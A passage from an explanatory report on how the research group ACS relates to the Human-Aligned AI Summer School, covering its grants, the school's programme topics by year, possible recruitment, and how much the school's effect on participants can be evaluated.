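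This money was for the group. The three known LTFF grants for the school, which total $385,000, came from a different source. ACS staff may have spent some of their paid time preparing the school, but no published budget shows this.

### ACS themes in the school's programme

The group's influence on the school is easiest to see in 2026. *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026* lists "complex systems alignment" as a topic, which is almost the group's name. The organizers had planned a similar topic in 2024. In 2025 they included cooperation among many agents, bounded rationality, and gradual disempowerment, the last about six months after the paper on it appeared. But Braun had lectured on bounded rationality in 2018, before ACS existed, so some of the overlap reflects the organizers' long-standing interests.

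Most of the programme came from outside ACS's own research. Systems with many parties were one of six topics in 2024 and one of five in 2026. RLHF and the other training methods come largely from AI companies and machine-learning research, and the arguments about mesa-optimization and scheming from an older literature on AI risk. The natural abstraction hypothesis is associated with John Wentworth, whose work on agency the ACS founders listed among the closest to their own. The invitations do not list hierarchical agency or people with conflicting wants, two of the four founding ideas, as separate topics, although the 2025 sessions on theories of agency could have covered both.

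A student who attended the whole course would therefore have learned much more about the field than about ACS. This breadth probably makes the school more useful to ACS too, because its members can hear about subjects they do not work on and meet people who had no prior interest in their agenda.

### Recruits, collaborators and students

ACS has reason to look for such people. Kulveit told Filan that the group had far more interesting questions than capacity and was slightly overstretched. *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* sought newcomers with strong technical backgrounds. People with that background would also suit much of the group's research. The 2026 programme set aside time for networking and for brainstorming projects. A student who met Kulveit or Gavenčiak there could later write a master's or doctoral dissertation under their supervision, after fulfilling Charles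 University's course requirements.

No published source seems to name anybody who did this. There is also no documented case of a participant who later joined ACS, published with it or entered alignment research because of the school.

There is little record of how ACS's members joined the group, though any of them may have attended a school. The Center for Theoretical Study's undated *Natural and artificial intelligence* page lists Kulveit as coordinator, along with Gavenčiak, Böhm, Clem von Stengel, Nora Ammann and Marek Hudík. All but Hudík were already in the group in May 2024. Theia Pearson-Vogel, Martin Vanek and Raymond Douglas gave ACS as their affiliation on the 2026 paper. Only Ammann's route into the group is recorded. She worked half-time for ACS while developing PIBBSS, the fellowship she had founded with TJ Jha and Gajdova.

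In the recorded links between the school and the group's collaborators, the collaboration came first. Leech helped write the founding post in 2022 and spoke at the school in 2025. Kulveit mentioned working with the Cooperative AI Foundation more than a year before Hammond, who worked there, was listed as a 2025 speaker. The 2025 school therefore did not create these relationships, though it may have strengthened them.

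ACS also meets people through public job advertisements and through events it has run on active inference and alignment. In March 2025 Kulveit and Gajdova announced a separate summer workshop on collective cognition. Even if a future member of ACS had attended the school, they might have found the group through one of these.

The organizers have not published a follow-up survey, a list of alumni or any record of what participants did next. Unsourced claims that alumni went on to work in alignment are not evidence that the school had an effect. Even a confirmed case would not show this, because somebody willing to spend four days of the summer on the subject would quite likely have done the same anyway. A fairer test would compare participants a year or two later with applicants whom the organizers narrowly turned down.

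The school's value depends heavily on how many people it brings into the field who would otherwise have done something else. The LTFF paid $115,000 toward the 2025 school, which is $23,000 per person if the school brought in five such people. If it brought in only one, the LTFF paid more for that person than the lowest annual salary ACS was offering researchers that October.
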